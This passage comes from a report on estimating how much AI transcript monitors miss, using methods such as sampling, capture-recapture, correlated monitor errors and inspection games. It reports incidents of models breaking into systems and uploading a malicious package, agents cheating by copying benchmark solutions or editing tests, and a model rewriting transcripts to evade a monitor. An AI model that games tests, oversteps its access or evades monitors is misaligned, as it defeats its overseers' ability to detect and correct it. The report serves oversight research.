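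Anthropic then made the test harder by having Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of rewriting and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against these monitors.

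### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Planted cases test a monitor on misbehaviour that someone has imagined. People can look for misbehaviour that happened by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of unflagged items that the search should have caught.

The travel company's monitor originally flagged 125 transcripts, 80 of them correctly, and left 875 unflagged. If staff read 200 of the 875 at random and found five wrong-card payments, they would estimate about 22 misses among all 875, and so a sensitivity of 80 out of 102, or 78%. The true figure is 80%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 61% to 92%, but the estimate is still useful.

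The test is much less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's wide scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged at the first stage. If people read 3,000 of them at random and found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 472,000 transcripts containing it. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to read about 112 million transcripts and find none, which would take 28 million hours at 15 minutes each.

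A low elusion rate can also make a poor monitor look good. If a collection of 10 million transcripts contains ten bad ones, a monitor that flags nothing has an elusion rate of one in a million and a sensitivity of zero. The elusion rate means little unless the company also says how many bad transcripts the monitor found.

Anthropic has done some reading of this kind. For key uses of AI scoring, including its training monitors, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a "substantial minority" of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the AI's scores. Anthropic reported that they did not see many important misses, but did not say how many transcripts they read. As a rough illustration, people could read 160 transcripts in 40 hours at 15 minutes each. If a third were chosen at random and none of those contained a miss, the upper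 bound on the rate of misses would be nearly 6%. A sample of that size would be enough to notice a monitor that often overlooked a common problem, but too small to notice one that overlooked a rare problem.

### How lawyers check automated document review

The closest established practice comes from litigation. In American lawsuits, each side usually has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and lawyers often use software to find them among millions of files. The other side has a strong interest in knowing what the software missed, so courts and researchers have had to think about recall, the legal field's term for sensitivity.

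In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron reported on lawyers who had searched a database of about 40,000 documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and estimated that the true figure was about 20%. Some of the missing documents called the accident at the centre of the case an "event" or a "situation", so a search for "accident" did not find them. The lawyers saw only the documents they had retrieved, so they had no reason to doubt their searches.

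Later methods did better. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human reviewers with two leading teams that had used software to help classify documents in a research competition. The software-assisted teams had an average recall of about 77%, compared with 59% for the human reviewers. If the people reading the unflagged sample in an elusion test likewise overlook four bad items in ten, the test will underestimate how many the monitor missed.

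Courts have accepted recall well below 100%. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case from 2012, the defendants proposed a target of 75%. Their software selected about 173,000 of roughly 1.3 million documents. Sampling suggested that 80% of the selected documents and 2.9% of the rest were relevant, for a recall of about 81%. That 2.9% represents around 33,000 relevant documents that the software missed.

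A 2018 order in the case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* set out a more careful check. An expert reads a mixed sample of up to 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers marked as relevant, 500 they marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The expert does not know which group a document came from, so they cannot simply defer to the earlier decision. The order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but did not treat it as a pass mark.

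An AI company could easily copy the blind reading by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts before giving them to staff, but copying the 75% would be harder to justify. A lawsuit can often proceed fairly without a quarter of the relevant emails, because many of them repeat one another. If a scan misses a quarter of the break-ins, some victims never learn that a model broke into their systems. Relevant documents are also common enough in most lawsuits for a sample of a few thousand to contain some.

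### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two reviewers who search the same transcripts separately.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 bad transcripts and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the bad transcripts, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50:

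total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together, the reviewers found 46 different transcripts, so about four were missed by both. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 46 and 55. The method is attractive for rare misbehaviour because nobody has to plant examples or read a large unflagged sample.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the collection contained another 50 bad transcripts that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50.

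The formula's result can be misleading when the searches are not independent, and Anthropic's two were not, because it already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second. The July search found three incidents, and the later scan found those three and one more. The formula gives a total of (3 × 4) / 3, or exactly four, which would mean that nothing remained to be found.

### Comparing the monitor with outside reports

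A company can also collect cases that people found without the monitor and check whether the monitor flagged them. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its monitor for coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour they had not reported.

This is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many reports there were and what they were about. If there were ten reports and the monitor flagged all of them, we could be 95% confident that its sensitivity to such cases is at least 74%. Employees tend to report what they can see, such as a deleted file or an agent that ignores an instruction. A monitor could catch all of that and still miss a subtle flaw in code that no employee noticed.

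Anthropic's experience shows that each source can catch what the other misses. Its pipeline found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected, but Anthropic had to learn of Claude Mythos Preview's two mistaken job deletions another way.

METR has used similar reasoning to criticise Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing and attempts to read the model's internal states. METR's main disagreement, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), is about the assessment's sensitivity. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and inferred that there might be more, some possibly more severe. It was also concerned that the model could tell when it was being tested.

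METR gave cheating as one example of clear misbehaviour. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it used different set-ups and detection procedures for the two models. METR also objected that Anthropic had never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without that, nobody can work out how sensitive the assessment needed to be.

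METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is also an inference from a lack of reports. An early version of the same model had carried out the January break-in, which nobody had yet noticed. The break-in shows that a serious case can go unreported for months, though it does not refute METR's conclusion about catastrophes.

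METR recommended that Anthropic try to defeat its own review processes, including its monitoring of coding agents and its scans of training environments. It also wanted people to verify the AI's judgements in important reviews.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

If misbehaviour is fairly common, a company can use a small set of human judgements to correct an AI judge's estimate of its rate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues set out a general form of this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The AI judges every transcript, and people judge a random sample. The company starts with the AI's rate for the whole collection, then adds the human rate in the sample minus the AI's rate in the same sample.

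Suppose an AI judge marks 4% of 100,000 transcripts as bad, and people read a random 1,000 of them. The AI had marked 45 of the 1,000 as bad. People agree about 28 of those, reject 17, and find eight that the AI missed, for a total of 36 bad transcripts. The AI's count in the sample was too high by nine in 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 4% gives a corrected rate of 3.1% for the whole collection.

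The 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 4.1%. Without the AI, the company would have needed nearly 1,400 human judgements, rather than 1,000, for the same precision. The more often the AI agrees with people, the fewer human judgements are needed. If the AI is poor, the interval widens, but the estimate is still right on average.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates an AI judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from human-labelled examples, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, and widens the confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. Many users of the formula treat these rates as known, which makes their results look more precise than they are.

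Neither correction helps much with very rare misbehaviour, because a small random sample will almost certainly contain none of it. People would then correct the false alarms in the sample but learn nothing about the misses. Both methods also assume the human labels are correct. If a persuasive chain of thought misleads both the human readers and the monitor, their judgements will agree and the correction will not remove the error.

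### Misbehaviour nobody thought to describe

A company can plant only cases it has thought of, and a monitor tends to flag what its instructions describe. If the travel company's agents began quietly enrolling customers in a paid loyalty scheme, a monitor set up to flag wrong-card payments would probably miss it. The company could have measured that monitor's sensitivity to wrong-card payments perfectly and still not know about the enrollments.

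*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how some agents cheated on SWE-bench, a coding test. They used git log, a command that lists earlier changes to a program, to find the official solution and copy it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action, the model labelled the command "a routine investigation step". It identified the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem.

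Hodoscope looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of runs compared with another. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on two tests. The tool splits each run into single actions, and an AI model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out details specific to the task. A second model converts the summaries into numbers so that similar actions sit close together on a two-dimensional map. The tool then calculates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. People inspect the areas where the difference is greatest and decide whether the behaviour is a problem.

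Zhong and colleagues tried this on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of tests. They counted how many actions a person would have to read, in Hodoscope's suggested order and in random order, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour.

| Test | Comparison | Misbehaviour | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 with other models | Copying removed code from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
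| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible and ordinary tasks | Changing the tests to get a pass | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder with four other models | Finding solutions in the project's history | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The Commit0 flaw was previously unknown. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The other two problems were already known, and the researchers used them to check that Hodoscope could rediscover known problems.

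These figures measure how quickly a reader finds a first example in a group that contains many, and are not estimates of sensitivity. In the ImpossibleBench group, about 1.1% of actions were misbehaviour, a far higher rate than seven bad runs in 481 million. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The method also loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. If all the travel company's agents had always enrolled customers in the loyalty scheme, comparing the agents would not have revealed it.

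Once people have found a new kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor, but this doesn't always improve the monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of several AI judges and measured each judge's sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4.1's sensitivity rose from 36% to 44%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because it focused on the examples at the expense of other forms of cheating. After updating a monitor to catch a new problem, a company therefore needs to repeat its planted-case tests with the old problems as well as the new one.

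## Do more monitors help if they make the same mistakes?

A company that knows its monitor misses some bad transcripts can run a second monitor over the same collection and review whatever either one flags. A bad transcript escapes review only if both monitors miss it. How often that happens depends on each monitor's miss rate and on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

### What a second monitor adds

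Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad transcripts. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Monitors with correlated errors miss the same transcripts more often than that. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both monitors miss exactly the same transcripts. If each has a miss rate of m, the share of bad transcripts that both miss is

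m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. If each monitor misses 10% of the cases it should catch and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two terms are 1% and 4.5%, so 5.5% of those cases get past both monitors.

| Correlation | Bad transcripts that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
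|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two monitors each flag 900 of 1,000 bad transcripts and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both will miss the same 55. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect only ten to escape. Capture–recapture would give an even lower estimate of about two, because the monitors would flag 855 transcripts in common.

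Monitors' errors are often correlated because some transcripts are hard for any monitor. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 bad transcripts contain no sign of the harm, so every monitor misses them, and each monitor also misses another 50 by chance. One monitor misses 100 transcripts, two together miss about 53, and three together miss just over 50. Adding more monitors can't bring the total below 50.

Monitors can miss the same transcripts even when each one catches most of the hard cases. If monitors miss 1% of one half of the bad transcripts and 19% of the other half, their average miss rate is 10%. Two such monitors would both miss 1.8% of the bad transcripts, instead of the 1% expected if all were equally hard to catch, even if different people had built them without any contact.

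Running the same model again with the same instructions usually helps least, because a second pass can correct only the mistakes that vary from one pass to the next. If 80 of a monitor's 100 misses come from how the model interprets the transcripts and 20 from chance, a second pass will still miss about 80. Repeated passes are more useful when each covers a different part of a long transcript.

Adding a second monitor also produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million harmless transcripts, the second could add as many as 10,000 false flags. The company could instead review only the transcripts that both monitors flag, but in the example with a correlation of 0.5, this would lower sensitivity to 85.5%, below that of either monitor alone.

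### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on another million.

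The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The programmers came from two universities, but in a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others had overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

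Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the more obvious, individual mistakes and leave the shared ones. If a company debugs a monitor on familiar cases, the remaining errors could likewise be mostly ones that other monitors also make.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method disputed the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

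### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and several studies have found that they often make the same mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 37 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and finds 160 that every model got wrong. The models often chose the same wrong answer, and sometimes all 37 did. When all 37 agreed, the answer key may sometimes have been wrong instead of the models, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain all the overlap that later studies found.

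Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied much larger sets of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both erred, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

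Those percentages can't go directly into the formula above. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a yes-or-no monitor can miss in only one way. The relevant figure for monitoring is how often both are wrong on the same item.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven companies decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two monitors each missed 10% of bad transcripts and their errors had the same correlation, about 4.5% of bad transcripts would get past both.

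Kohli converted this to a number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the same correction that applies to sampling similar runs from one test. Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As more judges are added, the number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If the judges had made errors independently, we would expect fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

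Changing the prompt's wording or the randomness of the output hardly affected the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. By a similar measure, ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

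Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were reasonable readings. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 in a separate test of choosing the better of two AI responses. None of this involved reading agent transcripts, and most of the models are well out of date. Newer models might be less alike, but the earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable.

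Kim and colleagues illustrated the floor with a simulated job market. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, but almost everyone would have had at least one if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so some of this agreement may have been correct. Still, if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, their chance of an interview elsewhere was much lower than the number of firms would suggest.

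### When a model judges similar work or its own

A monitor's mistakes can be correlated with those of the model it reviews, as well as with those of other monitors. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own, and it marked wrong answers as correct when both models had chosen them. The judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

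Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge avoids this. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

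These studies used factual questions, but the same thing could happen in transcript review. A monitor that would itself treat any saved card as fair to use would probably not flag the Lisbon booking.

A model can also be more lenient towards something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and computer actions, which appeared either as material from the user in a fresh conversation or in the model's own earlier output. In one coding test, the chance that a working piece of code was rated above a broken one fell from 99% to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code written by following malicious instructions planted in a project's files when the code appeared as their own output.

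Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by others will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own actions.

A separate monitor that reads the finished transcript in a new conversation avoids most of this bias at little extra cost. It can still miss the same problems as the agent if both use the same model or similar ones.

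### How Anthropic's monitor repeated a model's mistake

In its September assessment, Anthropic replayed three of its 2026 incidents through several monitors. One combined the first stage of its offline monitoring, in which Claude Opus 4.8 follows written instructions, with the second-stage filter. Anthropic designed this pipeline mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. It tested the pipeline on some transcripts with and without the chain of thought.

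It also tested two kinds of live monitor that it does not use during cybersecurity tests. Auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions in products such as Claude Code, and the cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude for attacks.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, malicious package | Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | Research model, break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with chain of thought | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught the incident |
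| Offline, without chain of thought | About 50% | Not reported | Apparently no flags |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% | Over 40% |

Anthropic concluded that the offline pipeline would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It did not explain why flags on 1% of the actions would not have been enough, but a few scattered flags might not stand out in a cybersecurity test, where agents are supposed to attack systems.

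The monitor had to decide whether Mythos 5's actions were harmful and whether the exercise permitted them. Mythos 5 kept writing that the environment was simulated. If that had been true, uploading the package would have harmed nobody, so a monitor that believed this could reason correctly from it and still approve the upload. Without the chain of thought, the monitor had to judge from the tool calls and their results.

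Opus 4.8 may also have been inclined to make the same mistake. Anthropic stopped the transcripts at key moments and asked nine models whether the systems involved were real. On the transcripts from Mythos 5 and the research model, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the least likely to acknowledge that the systems were real. They did so at most about 22% of the time, compared with 65% and 79% for the newer Mythos 5.1. But the models had read the original reasoning before answering. Opus 4.8 flagged half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see that reasoning, so the reasoning probably explains more of the failure than any shared bias does.

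Two monitors from different companies could therefore fail together if both read the same persuasive explanation. Teaching a monitor to distrust claims about simulations would help with transcripts like Mythos 5's, but not necessarily with others. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

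A year earlier, Howe and Carroll (2025) had produced a smaller version of this failure in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, toward behaviors such as complying with harmful requests or choosing risky options, then gave it written rules that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model broke the rules more often and produced more elaborate excuses. One excuse was that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

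Howe and Carroll used the original, untrained Llama model as the monitor. In a growing number of cases, it recognised a violation when given only the rules and the final answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, but they cautioned that companies often use small monitors to save time and money. Anthropic's result suggests that using a stronger monitor may not be enough, because Opus 4.8 is much more capable than either monitor in that experiment. How the monitor compares with the model it monitors may matter more.

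### When the reasoning reveals the problem

Removing the chain of thought from every transcript would be a mistake, because it may contain evidence that a monitor needs. Anthropic's pipeline would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Anthropic thinks the actions and their results alone may not have shown that any harm had occurred. If the model had carried on without comment, as it usually did in later reruns, the monitor might have found nothing to flag.

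*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures something similar in openly available reasoning models that received misleading hints with their questions. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged that the hint had influenced it, the visible answer did not mention this. For two of the models, the share was more than 90%. A monitor that read only the answers would miss these cases. In another 11.8% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so reading both would not have helped.

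An agent's tool calls usually reveal more than a short answer to a question does, so these percentages probably overstate what a monitor loses by reading only actions. But intentions can matter as much as actions, and a monitor that reads only actions may have to guess the agent's intentions, as with the Lisbon booking.

The company can instead run the monitor twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and review what either run flags. This would probably have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents. The run without the chain of thought costs less because the text is shorter. However, Anthropic's replay results do not include a false positive rate for the monitor without reasoning. In ordinary cybersecurity tests, it might flag many permitted attacks because it cannot see the agent's reasoning, which could have explained them.

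### Choosing monitors that fail differently

The company can measure how often monitors miss the same cases by running candidate monitors on the same planted cases. If its first monitor misses 30 of 300, the most useful second monitor is the one that catches the most of those 30, even if it does worse on the other 270. The result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour in the planted cases, but measuring is much better than assuming that the monitors' mistakes are independent.

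One option is to use a monitor from another company, but the evidence that this helps is modest. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. Using only the best model from each of the seven companies made the panel slightly less independent, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. The AI company would also have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or itself run an openly available model, which may be less capable.

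Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI built its monitor with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. OpenAI also reviews each session several times with different monitors, some of them older models. An older model may share fewer of the newest one's mistakes, but it will probably make more of its own.

That can still be a good trade. When two monitors have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the share of bad transcripts that both miss is

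m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If the main monitor misses 10% of cases, adding an older one that misses 30% would leave 5.7% undetected if the correlation between their misses is 0.2. Adding one as good as the first, but with a correlation of 0.5, would leave 5.5%. The weaker monitor would be almost as useful, though it might raise more false alarms. Older models aren't always cheaper to run, and a small model trained on a larger one's output may miss the same cases. To check whether the older models are worth the expense, OpenAI could count the confirmed cases that only they flagged.

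The evidence for giving monitors different information or instructions is stronger, and comes from Anthropic's replay. Auto mode blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, which the offline monitor would probably have missed. But it blocked only 7% in the research model's incident, which the offline monitor would have caught. Anthropic thinks the low rate may be because auto mode is instructed not to block the intended work of such exercises. Three incidents are too few to estimate a correlation, but the two monitors had different weaknesses in these incidents.

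The cyber classifiers' success is less convincing because they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, when the models were doing only what the exercise asked. The high flag rates show that the classifiers recognise hacking, but not that they can tell when it is unauthorised.

Fixed rules give the same result however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. The travel company could have an ordinary program compare the card the customer chose with the card the agent charged, and flag any difference. This check would cost almost nothing to run. But it covers only the cases someone thought to write a rule for, and it would flag a charge even if the customer had agreed to switch cards halfway through. Anthropic now allows its outside evaluators to use either rules or AI models for live monitoring, provided that the monitor is given the scope of the exercise.

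Network logs also don't depend on what the model writes, so they could have alerted evaluators to the research model's scan of thousands of systems even if the model had not mentioned the harm. To use the logs, evaluators have to collect them and know which connections the test allows.

A monitor can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes one such tool, which detects when a model is reasoning to justify an answer it already favours, and compares it with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. These tools require access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers usually don't have. In Anthropic's own investigation, such tools produced only weak evidence.

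Human reviewers are the most expensive addition, but Kohli's estimate suggests that their errors are less alike than those of AI judges. It makes sense to have them read the transcripts on which monitors disagree, but unanimous verdicts need checking too. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them, all of which reviewers would have missed if they had read only the disagreements.

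A model's reasoning can sway human readers too. In July, Anthropic knew the systems were real but relied too heavily on Claude's chain of thought when it concluded that Claude had believed they were simulated. A company could reduce this risk by having reviewers record a judgement of the actions and results before they read the model's explanation.

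## What changes when the model has a reason to avoid detection?

A company that has tested its monitor on a fair sample of past accidents, such as an agent charging the wrong card, can expect similar results on future ones. Some accidents are harder to recognise than others, but the mix will probably stay much the same from month to month because the agent isn't choosing mistakes that are hard to spot. An agent or a user who is trying to avoid notice will choose conduct that the monitor tends to miss, so the company can't expect its test results to hold in those cases. Auditors treat fraud as harder to detect than error for much the same reason.

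### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Suppose the travel company has improved its monitor, which now catches 90% of accidental wrong-card payments. It catches only 5% of one kind, but that kind makes up just 2% of the accidents, so the monitor can still reach 90% overall by catching about 92% of the rest. Now suppose an employee who wants to misuse customers' cards learns of this weakness. That employee will make only payments of that kind, and the monitor will catch only 5% of them.

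The average is a weighted sum:

average sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is the monitor's sensitivity to one kind of misbehaviour, and each w is that kind's share of all cases. Someone trying to avoid detection changes the shares. If they know the monitor well, they can engage only in the kind with the lowest s, which reduces overall sensitivity to that worst-case value. If they know it only slightly, overall sensitivity will fall between the lowest s and the average. Training that rewarded unflagged conduct can also move a model towards the kind with the lowest s, even if the model has no information about the monitor.

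The company can test its monitor on every kind of misbehaviour it has thought of and report the lowest result. In Anthropic's April tests, results for different sets of artificial cases ranged from 32% to 100%. But the monitor may do worse on a kind nobody has tested, so the lowest measured result is at best an upper limit on how well it would do in the worst case.

Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package was neither clearly an accident nor clearly concealment. In his September letter, Casar quoted Anthropic as saying the model had recognised that the upload would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. Casar replied that his earlier question about evidence from outside the transcripts had asked Anthropic to rule out exactly this. A model that reasons its way to a convenient belief may not be hiding anything, but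 it can affect a monitor that reads its reasoning in much the same way as concealment would.

### Inspection games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this kind of problem as an inspection game. An inspector checks whether the rules have been followed, and an inspectee may break them. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace the subject to 1960s work on arms control and survey later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

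An inspection game can be treated as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In an ordinary test, an analyst decides from data whether anything is wrong, and the data do not depend on how the analyst will read them. In an inspection game, the party being inspected can manipulate the data to conceal a violation, so the inspector has to judge a test by how well it performs against the most misleading data a violator could produce.

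Inspectors often do best by being unpredictable, as a small example shows. Suppose the travel company has a bookings desk and a refunds desk, and one employee can read a day's transcripts from either desk but not both. The employee recognises 90% of the misconduct in the bookings transcripts but only 45% in the refund transcripts, which are harder to follow. The violator knows how the employee plans to choose a desk, including any odds, but not the result of the day's random draw.

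| Reading plan | Accidents caught, if equally common at both desks | Chance of catching a violator who picks the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Always bookings | 45% | 0% |
| Always refunds | 22.5% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each day | 34% | 22.5% |
| Each day, a one in three chance of bookings, otherwise refunds | 30% | 30% |

The employee would catch the most accidents by always reading bookings, but a violator would respond by moving to refunds. Under the plan in the last row, the violator has the same 30% chance of being caught at either desk. Changing the odds of reading each desk would lower that chance at one of them. The employee also spends more time on the transcripts they read less well, and catches a third fewer accidents than if they always read bookings.

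The draw has to be random. If the employee read bookings every third day on a fixed schedule, the proportions would be the same, but a violator who knew the schedule could break the rules only on the other days and never get caught.

Even when a monitor reads every transcript, the company still has to make choices, such as which unflagged transcripts people will read. It loses much of the benefit if the agents or staff under review can predict those choices.

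### A full scan beside a small random audit

Suppose the company's monitor scans every transcript and catches 90% of accidental misconduct but only 5% of the misconduct that a model trying to avoid detection would choose. Staff also audit a random 1% of transcripts and recognise 90% of the misconduct in them. The audit's chance of catching any particular case is 1% of 90%, or 0.9%.

The scan is 100 times as likely as the audit to catch a given accident, but only between five and six times as likely to catch a given act by the violator. It is still better than the audit if the violator acts once.

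The comparison between the scan and the audit can change if the violator repeats the conduct. How much repetition helps the scan depends on why the monitor misses violations. If it misses at random, each repetition gives it another 5% chance of flagging the conduct. But if the 5% means that the monitor has a one in 20 chance of recognising this conduct at all, it will flag either every repetition or none. Either way, the audit makes a new random draw each time.

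| Times the violator acts | Scan catches at least one, if misses vary by chance | Scan catches at least one, if it flags all or none | Audit catches at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 26% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% | 60% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 5% | 93% |

In the all-or-none case, the audit overtakes the scan at the sixth repetition. A real monitor would fall between the two columns, probably closer to all-or-none if the violator's transcripts are nearly identical, because a monitor using the same model and instructions tends to repeat its mistakes.

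The audit's figures generously assume that people recognise 90% of the violator's conduct too. If the violator chose conduct that also looked innocent to people, so that they recognised only 10% of it, the audit would have a 0.1% chance of catching each case.

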